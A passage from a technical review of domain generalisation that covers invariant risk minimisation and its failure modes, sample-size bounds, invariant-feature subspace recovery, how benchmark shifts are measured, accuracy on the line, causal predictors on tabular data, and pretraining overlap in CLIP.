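*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* repeated the test with neural networks on coloured digits and found similar test losses for IRMv1 and pooled training. The networks that best minimised the training objective did about as badly as predicting 0 for every image. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer with a network that processed the digit and colour separately.

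In the two-input example, the solution moves smoothly from the pooled predictor to the worse one as the penalty weight rises. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) applies Landau theory, a physical theory of phase transitions, to invariant learning and estimates critical strengths in its experiments.

### When invariance holds but the choice is still wrong

Full IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, both $0.3X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ are invariant, but no invariant predictor uses both inputs. The predictor $0.3X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between domains from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects $0.3X_2$, although its loss approaches 0.50 in the worst domain.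 The V-REx penalty would favour $0.3X_1$ because its loss is the same in every domain.

The paper also shows that invariance in the training domains need not extend to a whole family of domains, even when the distribution changes continuously with some setting, such as the brightness of a camera. It constructs a continuous family in which even infinitely many training domains are not enough to identify the right invariances, because the distribution starts to change differently outside the range they cover.

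The result is much stronger if the probabilities are analytic functions of the setting, meaning that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere, as with polynomials. If there are also only finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two different domains are enough for full IRM to identify all predictors that are invariant across the family. This does not contradict the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because their features can take infinitely many values. The guarantee for IRMv1's exact constraint is weaker because the proof requires infinitely many training domains.

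### When the network fits every training label

Krueger and colleagues suggested that the REx penalty has little effect once a network has memorised the training images, and arithmetic supports this. If two risks both lie between 0 and 0.001, their variance is at most 0.00000025, so V-REx with a penalty weight of 10,000 adds at most 0.0025 to the objective.

The IRMv1 penalty vanishes too. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$, let $m = y\,\phi(x)$, which is large when the network gives the right answer with high confidence. With cross-entropy, the derivative in the penalty is

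$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At $m=10$, the unweighted penalty is about $2\times10^{-7}$. At $m=20$, it is about $2\times10^{-15}$, so it would have almost no effect even when multiplied by the weight of about 91,257 from the original Colored MNIST experiment. The network can reduce the penalty further by becoming more confident, without changing the features it uses.

This helps explain why the matching penalty stayed above zero for longer than IRM's in the experiments of Mahajan and colleagues. Matching compares the features of paired inputs, which can differ even if the network classifies both correctly. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that when each domain has too little data, the IRMv1 penalty can be close to zero even though the network has not learned an invariant predictor.

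Label noise affects which features a network relies on while it is memorising. Suppose each of Colored MNIST's two training domains has 25,000 images. To fit every label, a network that uses colour has to memorise 7,500 exceptions, while one that uses shape has to memorise 12,500. If all the labels were correct and colour agreed with them 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, colour would still leave 7,500 exceptions but shape would leave none. Label noise therefore shifts the advantage from shape to colour. Once the network has memorised all the exceptions, the penalties cannot distinguish between the two solutions.

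### How many examples IRM needs

The exact constraint is also very sensitive to small random differences between samples, so in practice it needs some slack. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with three training domains in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Full IRM and the linear version both find the right predictor. If the three rates are instead 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the rates for colour, the linear version's only remaining solution is to predict 0 for every input.

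Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how many examples IRM needs if the average squared gradient may be as large as a small number $\epsilon$. Their linear model is close to that of Arjovsky and colleagues, but the noise in the label must have the same variance in every domain. The inputs are bounded, the method chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that includes the right one, and the training domains are diverse. The learned weights are then within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the correct ones with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the total number of examples exceeds

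$$\frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

where $L'$ is the largest derivative that a single example can contribute. Halving the distance from the correct weights requires 16 times as many examples. Pooled training does not reach these weights even with unlimited data if the inputs include effects of the label.

Under covariate shift, IRM and pooled training approach the same predictor, and IRM requires only slightly more examples to guarantee a given risk. When the size of $\mathcal{H}$ dominates the bound, the increase is about 4% for a million candidate rules and $\delta = 0.05$.

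Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. In one version, colour was linked to the label only through the selection of which images to include, so $P(Y \mid X)$ never changed, and neither IRM nor pooled training was clearly better. IRM did much better on the other three. On one of these, where the label noise also influenced the colour, IRM had a test error of 45%, compared with 70% for pooled training and 50% for random guessing.

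The guarantee extends to models in which the label is a polynomial function of its causes, but the number of training domains must grow in proportion to $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $p$ is the degree of the polynomial. For 20 inputs and degree 2, that means hundreds of domains, and more examples from the same few domains cannot replace them.

### Support overlap and the information bottleneck

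Classification has a further difficulty when the stable features determine the label completely, as the shape of an animal does in most photographs. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example with a stable feature that is 0 or 1 and equals the label, and a spurious feature that is also 0 or 1 and usually agrees with it. Consider the rule

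$$\text{predict 1 if}\quad \text{stable} + 0.5 \times \text{spurious} \ge 0.75.$$

This rule is right for all four combinations, so neither pooled training nor IRM based on error rates rules it out. But if the spurious feature takes the value 2 in a new domain, the rule labels every example there 1. More training domains would not help if the spurious feature were still always 0 or 1.

The *support* of a feature is the set of values it can take, and *support overlap* means that every value in the test domain also occurs in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove three results for linear classification. They assume that stable features determine the label, apart from random label flips at a constant rate, and that these features lie in a bounded region with a gap between the two classes.

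| What may take new values in the test domain | Pooled training | IRM | With an information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable features | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Only spurious features | Fails | Fails | Succeeds, under a further condition |
| Neither, and no new combinations | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

No method can offer a guarantee in the first row, because more than one boundary fits through the gap between the classes. If the stable features can take new values, a test domain may contain inputs that these boundaries classify differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because the training data can determine the exact weight of every stable feature, and the same weights apply to new values.

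The *information bottleneck* is a preference for predictions that retain as little information about the input as possible while remaining accurate. In the example above, using the spurious feature adds variation to the score without reducing the error, so the bottleneck removes it. The theorem assumes that each spurious feature equals a linear function of the stable features plus continuous noise. In practice, Ahuja and colleagues replace information with the variance of the output and minimise

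$$\sum_{e}\Big(R_e(\phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}R_e(w\cdot\phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives pooled training with a bottleneck, and $\gamma=0$ gives IRMv1. The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance penalty when a spurious feature predicts the label better than the stable features, as colour does in the original Colored MNIST. The table shows test accuracy.

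| Dataset | Pooled training | Pooled + bottleneck | IRM | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, covariate shift only | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO photographs | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results mostly follow the theory. The bottleneck helped pooled training on the three datasets where the stable features should determine the label, and the invariance penalty was necessary on the original Colored MNIST, where 50.2% is no better than guessing. For Colored MNIST, Ahuja and colleagues followed the tuning procedure of Arjovsky and colleagues. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that this procedure selected the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test domains. The Colored MNIST scores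 therefore depend on labelled test data.

In theory, the combined method should be the safest choice, since a developer rarely knows whether the stable features determine the label, but it was less reliable in practice. On a synthetic problem where the stable features do determine the label, its error was 0% with three training domains but 43% with six, compared with 2% for pooled training with the bottleneck on six. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning could close a similar gap on COCO, but this again raises the question of how to tune without the test domain.

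### Recovering the stable features directly

IRM does not use all the information in the training domains. In the lung example, the average shadow for patients with the disease is the same in every domain, but the average brightness and contrast change. *Invariant-feature subspace recovery* (ISR) detects such changes directly. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) introduced two versions, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov.

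ISR-Mean uses the average input within each class. With two training domains, the averages differ in the direction of more brightness and less contrast. Removing that direction leaves the shadow and the misleading sum of brightness and contrast, so two domains are not enough here either. A third domain with averages of 2 and 1 reveals the remaining spurious direction. In general, ISR-Mean needs one more domain than there are spurious features.

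ISR-Cov needs far fewer domains, because the number it needs does not grow with the number of spurious features. In the Gaussian model, if the spurious features have variance 1 in one domain and 2 in another, subtracting the two covariance matrices within a class cancels the stable features and leaves all the spurious ones, however many there are. The requirement of more than $d_e$ domains therefore comes from IRM's condition rather than from the data. However, the subtraction cannot identify the spurious features if their variances are equal across domains, as in the lung example.

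With more classes, each domain supplies more averages to compare. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) proves that with $k$ classes, about $d_s/k + 1$ training domains are enough for $d_s$ spurious dimensions. Three training domains could therefore be enough for up to 14 spurious dimensions on PACS, with seven classes, and 130 on Office-Home, with 65. The paper also extends the method to regression, where it needs $d_s+1$ domains.

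These guarantees rely on the Gaussian model's assumption that the stable features have the same distribution within each class in every domain. IRM does not need this assumption. If one hospital treats milder cases of pneumonia than another, the average shadow also differs between them, and ISR would remove the shadow as spurious. Class-conditional matching has the same weakness.

ISR can also work on the features of a trained network. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* reports that this raised worst-case accuracy on three image and text datasets. The networks must therefore have already learned useful stable features, and at least part of their error came from how the final classifier used them.

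### Can three to five domains be enough?

The table compares how many training domains each result requires for a problem with 20 input features, 10 stable and 10 spurious.

| Result | Training domains | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues | 13 | Linear regression, diverse domains |
| IRM, Rosenfeld and colleagues | 11 with equal variances, otherwise 12 | Linear mixing of Gaussian features, stable features fixed within each class |
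| ISR-Mean | 11 | Stable features fixed within each class |
| ISR with ten classes, Wang and Balasubramaniam | 2 | The same, with averages that vary differently for each class |

In DomainBed, methods train on two domains for Colored MNIST, three for most of the photograph collections, and five for Rotated MNIST and DomainNet. Under the equal-variance version of the Gaussian theorem, these numbers would be enough for one, two and four spurious features. Photographs and drawings probably differ in more ways than that, and their pixels are not linear mixtures of a few features. The number of domains seems less limiting for ISR on datasets with many classes, but ISR's other assumptions remain hard to check.

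All these results concern predictors that work under any change to the spurious features. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* instead assumes that the training domains are drawn at random from a family, and studies how many are needed to learn a rule that does reasonably well across the whole family. The paper introduces the *domain shattering dimension*, a property of the learning problem that determines this number. It also proves that this dimension is tightly related to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Any class of rules that can be learned from a single distribution can also be learned in this setting.

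Three to five random domains provide little evidence that a rule will work in new ones. Suppose a fixed rule fails in 10% of all domains. The chance that it works in every one of $k$ randomly chosen domains is $0.9^k$, so it takes 29 domains to bring this chance below 5%. With three domains, the same 5% threshold excludes only rules that fail in more than 63% of domains, and with five, those that fail in more than 45%. Choosing the best of many rules requires even more domains, because some bad rules will do well by luck.

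The four domains of PACS are not random draws either, since its designers chose the styles. The wildlife photographs on which Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM come closer to this setting, with 243 training cameras. If the cameras were a random sample and a fixed rule succeeded at all of them, that would be strong evidence that the rule fails at no more than about 1.2% of cameras.

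## 2021 to 2026: whether the benchmarks contain the shifts the methods address

A method that removes a spurious feature gains nothing in a test domain where that feature still predicts the label. When such a method only matches pooled training, the test data may be the reason. From 2021, several groups examined what kinds of shift the benchmark datasets contain and whether those shifts harm a model that relies on spurious features.

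### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways that features which don't cause the label can differ between training and test data. *Diversity shift* comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two, such as pencil strokes when all the training images are photographs. *Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both but whose relation to the label differs between them, such as the colours in Colored MNIST.

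Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the non-causal feature values $z$ that occur under only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur under both. The two measures are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} \big|p(z)-q(z)\big|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

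The first measure averages the share of training examples whose feature values never occur in the test data and the share of test examples whose values never occur in training. The second adds up the changes in label probabilities at each shared value, using a square root that gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose half the images in each domain are red and half are green, and colour matches the label 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test domain. The probability of each label given a colour changes by 0.8, so $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.8 and $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0. If every test image were blue instead, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ 0.

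For real images, nobody has a list of the non-causal features, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two measures in four steps:

1. Train a network to tell whether an example comes from the training or the test data, given the image and its label. Sample both sources and all classes equally often, so that differences in label shares play no part.
2. Take the features that this network has learned and estimate how densely each source fills the space of features.
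3. Assign the regions where one density is close to zero to diversity shift, and the rest to correlation shift.
4. Approximate the two integrals by random sampling, and use Bayes' rule to obtain the label probabilities.

On versions of Colored MNIST like the one above, the estimates of correlation shift were 10% to 20% below the exact values but ranked the versions correctly. MMD, the distance between mean embeddings, was 0.01 when the colours reversed and 1.00 when the test digits turned blue. MMD cannot detect the reversal because the images look the same overall and only their labels differ.

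The procedure requires labelled test data, so it can describe a benchmark, but a developer can't use it to predict the shift at an unseen hospital. By definition, a feature value that occurs in both domains and keeps its relation to the label also adds nothing to either measure, even if it becomes much more common.

### Different rankings under the two shifts

Most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured show mainly one kind of shift. It is diversity shift in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and the tumour slides of Camelyon17, and correlation shift in Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and a modified version of CelebA's celebrity photographs. Some datasets contain both. ImageNet-V2, a newer version of ImageNet, has a noticeable correlation shift, although people can hardly distinguish it from the original.

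According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the measures of covariate and concept shift introduced with NICO++, a later dataset, showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

Ye and colleagues then compared pooled training with 15 other methods on both groups of datasets, using a ResNet-18 for most datasets. They gave a method one point for each dataset on which it beat pooled training by more than pooled training's standard error, and subtracted one for each on which it fell short by more than that. The table shows accuracy and total points for pooled training and seven of the other methods.

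| Method | Average, four diversity datasets | Points | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| CORAL | 69.5% | 0 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
| V-REx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
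| Group DRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| DANN | 69.6% | −2 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

No method had a positive score on both groups. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier comparisons found so little difference between the methods and pooled training, and they recommend testing every method on both kinds of shift.

The points are a rough measure, though. MMD scores +2 on the diversity datasets despite a lower average accuracy than pooled training, because its loss of 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita counts only as much as its gain of 0.2 on PACS. It also gets a point on Colored MNIST for 50.7% accuracy, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

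There is especially little evidence that invariance penalties help with correlation shift in real photographs. The positive scores for V-REx and group DRO come entirely from Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues chose the settings using labelled test data. On CelebA and NICO together, only one of the 30 comparisons with pooled training showed a gain, and that was for RSC, which has no invariance penalty. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

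Wiles and colleagues studied a similar question at about the same time, dividing shifts into spurious correlations, features with little data, and features absent from training. According to *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, they found that image alterations and pretraining often helped, but the best method varied between datasets and nobody could pick it in advance.

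### Accuracy on the line

Another way to examine a benchmark is to train many models and plot their accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across a wide range of models. They found it on variants of the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images, on wildlife photographs and on a synthetic pose-estimation task. This correlation would help explain why validation on the training domains ranked settings so well in Zaveri's experiments on VLCS and Office-Home.

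If spurious features did serious harm, we would not expect a positive correlation between training and test accuracy. On Colored MNIST, following colour instead of shape raises training accuracy but lowers test accuracy, so the two should be negatively correlated across models that rely on colour to different degrees.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the positive correlation is a sign of a poorly chosen benchmark. If the spurious features in a dataset still help in its test domain, a model that uses them will score higher there than one that ignores them, so pooled training will often rank first.

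They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains that for this to happen, the spurious correlation must either reverse in the test domain or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small Gaussian example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature has mean $y$ in every domain, and a spurious feature has mean $y$ in training and $y\mu$ in the test domain. Both have variance 1, and they are independent given the label. A rule that predicts the sign of the stable feature plus $w$ times the spurious one has test accuracy

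$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+w\mu}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Pooled training chooses $w = 1$.

| Weight on the spurious feature | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, μ = 0.8 | Test accuracy, μ = 0.2 | Test accuracy, μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 80.2% | 50.0% |

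When the spurious feature keeps 80% of its strength, training and test accuracy rise together, and the stable rule comes last. The stable rule beats pooled training only if $\mu$, the fraction of its strength that the feature keeps, is below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. The correlation therefore has to lose more than half its strength, though it doesn't have to reverse. A benchmark can contain a real change in a spurious feature and still favour the models that use it.

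The training domains matter as much as the test domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to the three in DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, but the gap nearly closed when colour agreed with the label 20% of the time.

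The difference comes from colour's average accuracy across the training domains. If the three domains are equal in size and colour agrees with the label in 90%, 80% and 70% of images, colour is right 80% of the time overall, compared with 75% for shape. If the rates are instead 90%, 80% and 20%, colour is right only 63% of the time, so even training on the pooled data favours shape. Colour is equally misleading in the test domain in both cases, but only the first set of training domains tests whether a method can avoid relying on it.

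### How far the argument reaches

Salaudeen and colleagues surveyed the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They listed a few that meet their conditions and suggested looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new datasets. A pandemic changes who comes to a hospital and why, so it can break long-standing correlations.

However, the correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. In the Gaussian example with $\mu=-1$, suppose a better network doubles the mean of the stable feature without changing its noise. The accuracy of pooled training then rises from 92.1% to 98.7% on the training domain and from 50.0% to 91.0% on the test domain. The two accuracies rise together even though the spurious feature still does harm, since a rule without it would score 97.7% on the test domain. A positive correlation is therefore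 good evidence of a poorly chosen benchmark only if the models differ in how much they rely on spurious features.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that many researchers take the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. Under this competing explanation, the benchmarks are realistic and the methods address an unusual problem.

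Salaudeen and colleagues reply that an average over the whole test set can hide the harm. For example, suppose one model scores 70% on 55% of the test images and 60% on the rest, while a second scores 65% and 80%. The second model is better overall, at 71.8% compared with 65.5%, but worse on more than half the images. To find such cases, they developed OODSelect, a gradient-based search for test examples on which accuracy on the line does not hold. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data were less accurate.

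A search through thousands of examples could find some of these subsets by chance, or collect mislabelled images. The result is more convincing because the images in each subset have something recognisable in common. It shows that benchmarks with a good average can contain harmful spurious correlations, but not how often a deployed model would encounter them.

### Causal predictors on real tables

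Most image datasets do not identify the causes of the label, so they cannot be used to test directly whether causal features predict better in new domains. Tables of named variables allow this test. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used knowledge of the subject to select the variables that influence the outcome. They then trained one set of models on these variables and another on all available variables.

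The models with all the variables were more accurate in every task, in both the training domain and the new one. Models restricted to causes lost at least as much accuracy between the two domains. This is strong evidence against the general claim that causal features predict better after a shift. It does not contradict the theorems about invariant predictors, which concern the worst case over large interventions and often assume that the data include every direct cause. Ordinary survey and hospital data rarely include them all, and the shifts between domains may be mild.

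Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how large a shift must be before it pays to drop features. Their example has two causes and two effects of the outcome, like the risk factors and symptoms of skin cancer:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y,\qquad X_3 = Y + U_3 + \text{shift},\qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

Each noise term has variance 1. In the test domain, the means of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and the shift in $X_3$ all increase by $t$, while the mechanism for $X_4$ stays the same. The best training rule that uses all four inputs is their sum divided by 3. The change in $X_3$ therefore moves every prediction by $t/3$ and adds $t^2/9$ to the mean squared error.

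| Inputs used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only (X₁, X₂) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable effect (X₁, X₂, X₄) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using all four inputs is best until $t$ reaches about 1.22, and it beats using the causes alone until $t$ reaches about 2.45. Using the causes alone is never the best of the three rules, because it discards a symptom that remains informative. If real shifts are usually moderate, these results match the pattern that Nastl and Hardt found.

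The training domains may not be enough to identify which inputs are safe. If there are two training domains and they differ only in the mean of $X_1$, invariant causal prediction selects $X_1$ alone, and its error grows without limit as $t$ increases. IRM, V-REx and group DRO all give the same rule as pooled training, because that rule already works equally well in both domains.

Their main results concern a developer who also has a few labelled examples from the test domain, so the problem is domain adaptation. If two candidate rules differ in test error by $\Delta$, the developer needs on the order of $1/\Delta$ labelled test examples to choose between them, above a minimum that depends on the number of inputs. With fewer examples, no algorithm can reliably choose the better rule. In the example, the last two rules in the table differ by 0.056 at $t=1$ and by 0.83 at $t=3$, so the choice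 takes about 15 times as many examples at $t=1$. A wrong choice at $t=1$ also increases test error by much less.

With enough data from the training domains, causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large. It narrows the choice to a few candidate rules, and a small sample from the test domain can then show which ones predict poorly. Domain generalisation provides no such sample, so the developer has to decide in advance whether to accept lower accuracy under a small shift in exchange for protection against a large one.

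### Is a new domain new to a pretrained model?

All these comparisons assume that the test domain is new to the model, but a large training dataset may already contain it. A network may have been trained on thousands of sketches before a researcher holds out "sketches" as the unseen domain. Yu and colleagues note that the usual definition of domain generalisation does not explicitly address pretrained weights. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salaudeen describes a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

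The problem is greatest for models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and captions from across the web. CLIP can classify an image without further training (*zero-shot* classification) by comparing it with the written name of each class.

Researchers can measure directly whether particular test images occur in a pretraining set. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched for copies of benchmark images in large collections, including LAION, with about 400 million web images. Every benchmark they checked had some overlap with the pretraining collections. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%, and the highest total was 10%. They also cite an audit by CLIP's developers that found up to 21.5% overlap for some test sets.

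These figures are probably too low, because Ramos and colleagues set strict thresholds to avoid false matches. In a check on altered images, such as cropped or recoloured copies, they matched only 16% with the looser of their two thresholds. However, the benchmarks they searched for included COCO and ImageNet but not PACS, Office-Home or DomainNet. A model can also learn what sketches look like without seeing any sketch from the test set, so overlap of images is not the same as exposure to a domain.

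Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, looked at domains instead of single images. They used a network that scores how unfamiliar one set of images is relative to another, and found that the domains within each standard benchmark cluster closely together. They suggest that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data contained similar images. The role of the pretraining data is an inference from the measured clustering, which could equally mean that the domains are alike.

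They then trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Accuracy tended to be lower on datasets with a higher score for unfamiliarity (correlation −0.76). The score averages one part for the images, which had a correlation of only −0.10 with accuracy, and one for the class names, which had a correlation of −0.61. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from new classes, which is a different problem from recognising familiar classes in a new style.

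Son and colleagues made CLIP "unlearn" the domains of DomainNet to imitate a model that had never been trained on them. They trained it until a discriminator could not distinguish CLIP's features for DomainNet images from those for random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images. The control model received only the ordinary training.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
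|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet, photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| DomainNet, sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Average of the 33 other datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with the control, accuracy fell by about 9 points on average over DomainNet's six domains and by 4 points on the other datasets. This does not show how much of CLIP's original accuracy came from exposure to DomainNet's styles, because making drawings look like noise can destroy skills that a model would have learned from photographs alone. Accuracy on quick drawings fell to the level of random guessing among 345 classes, and the drop on the other datasets suggests that the unlearning removed more than the intended domains.

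Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test by filtering web images by domain before training CLIP on them. One of their training sets contained only natural images, so that drawings and paintings would be new to the model. Son and colleagues report that retraining on data filtered in this way lowered CLIP's performance on unfamiliar domains. Retraining provides better evidence than unlearning because the model sees the excluded styles only in images that the filter missed. The drop in performance supports the view that exposure to the test domains accounts for part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise.

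Pretraining also changes the effect of an invariance penalty. Son and colleagues found that applying adversarial feature matching directly to CLIP gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to forgetting, since a network trained to remove domain information may lose useful features it learned from many styles. Their method, CLIP-DCA, therefore lets the network keep information about style and discourages its use only in the final classification features. They report clear gains over earlier fine-tuning methods on the least familiar datasets and similar results on the more familiar ones.
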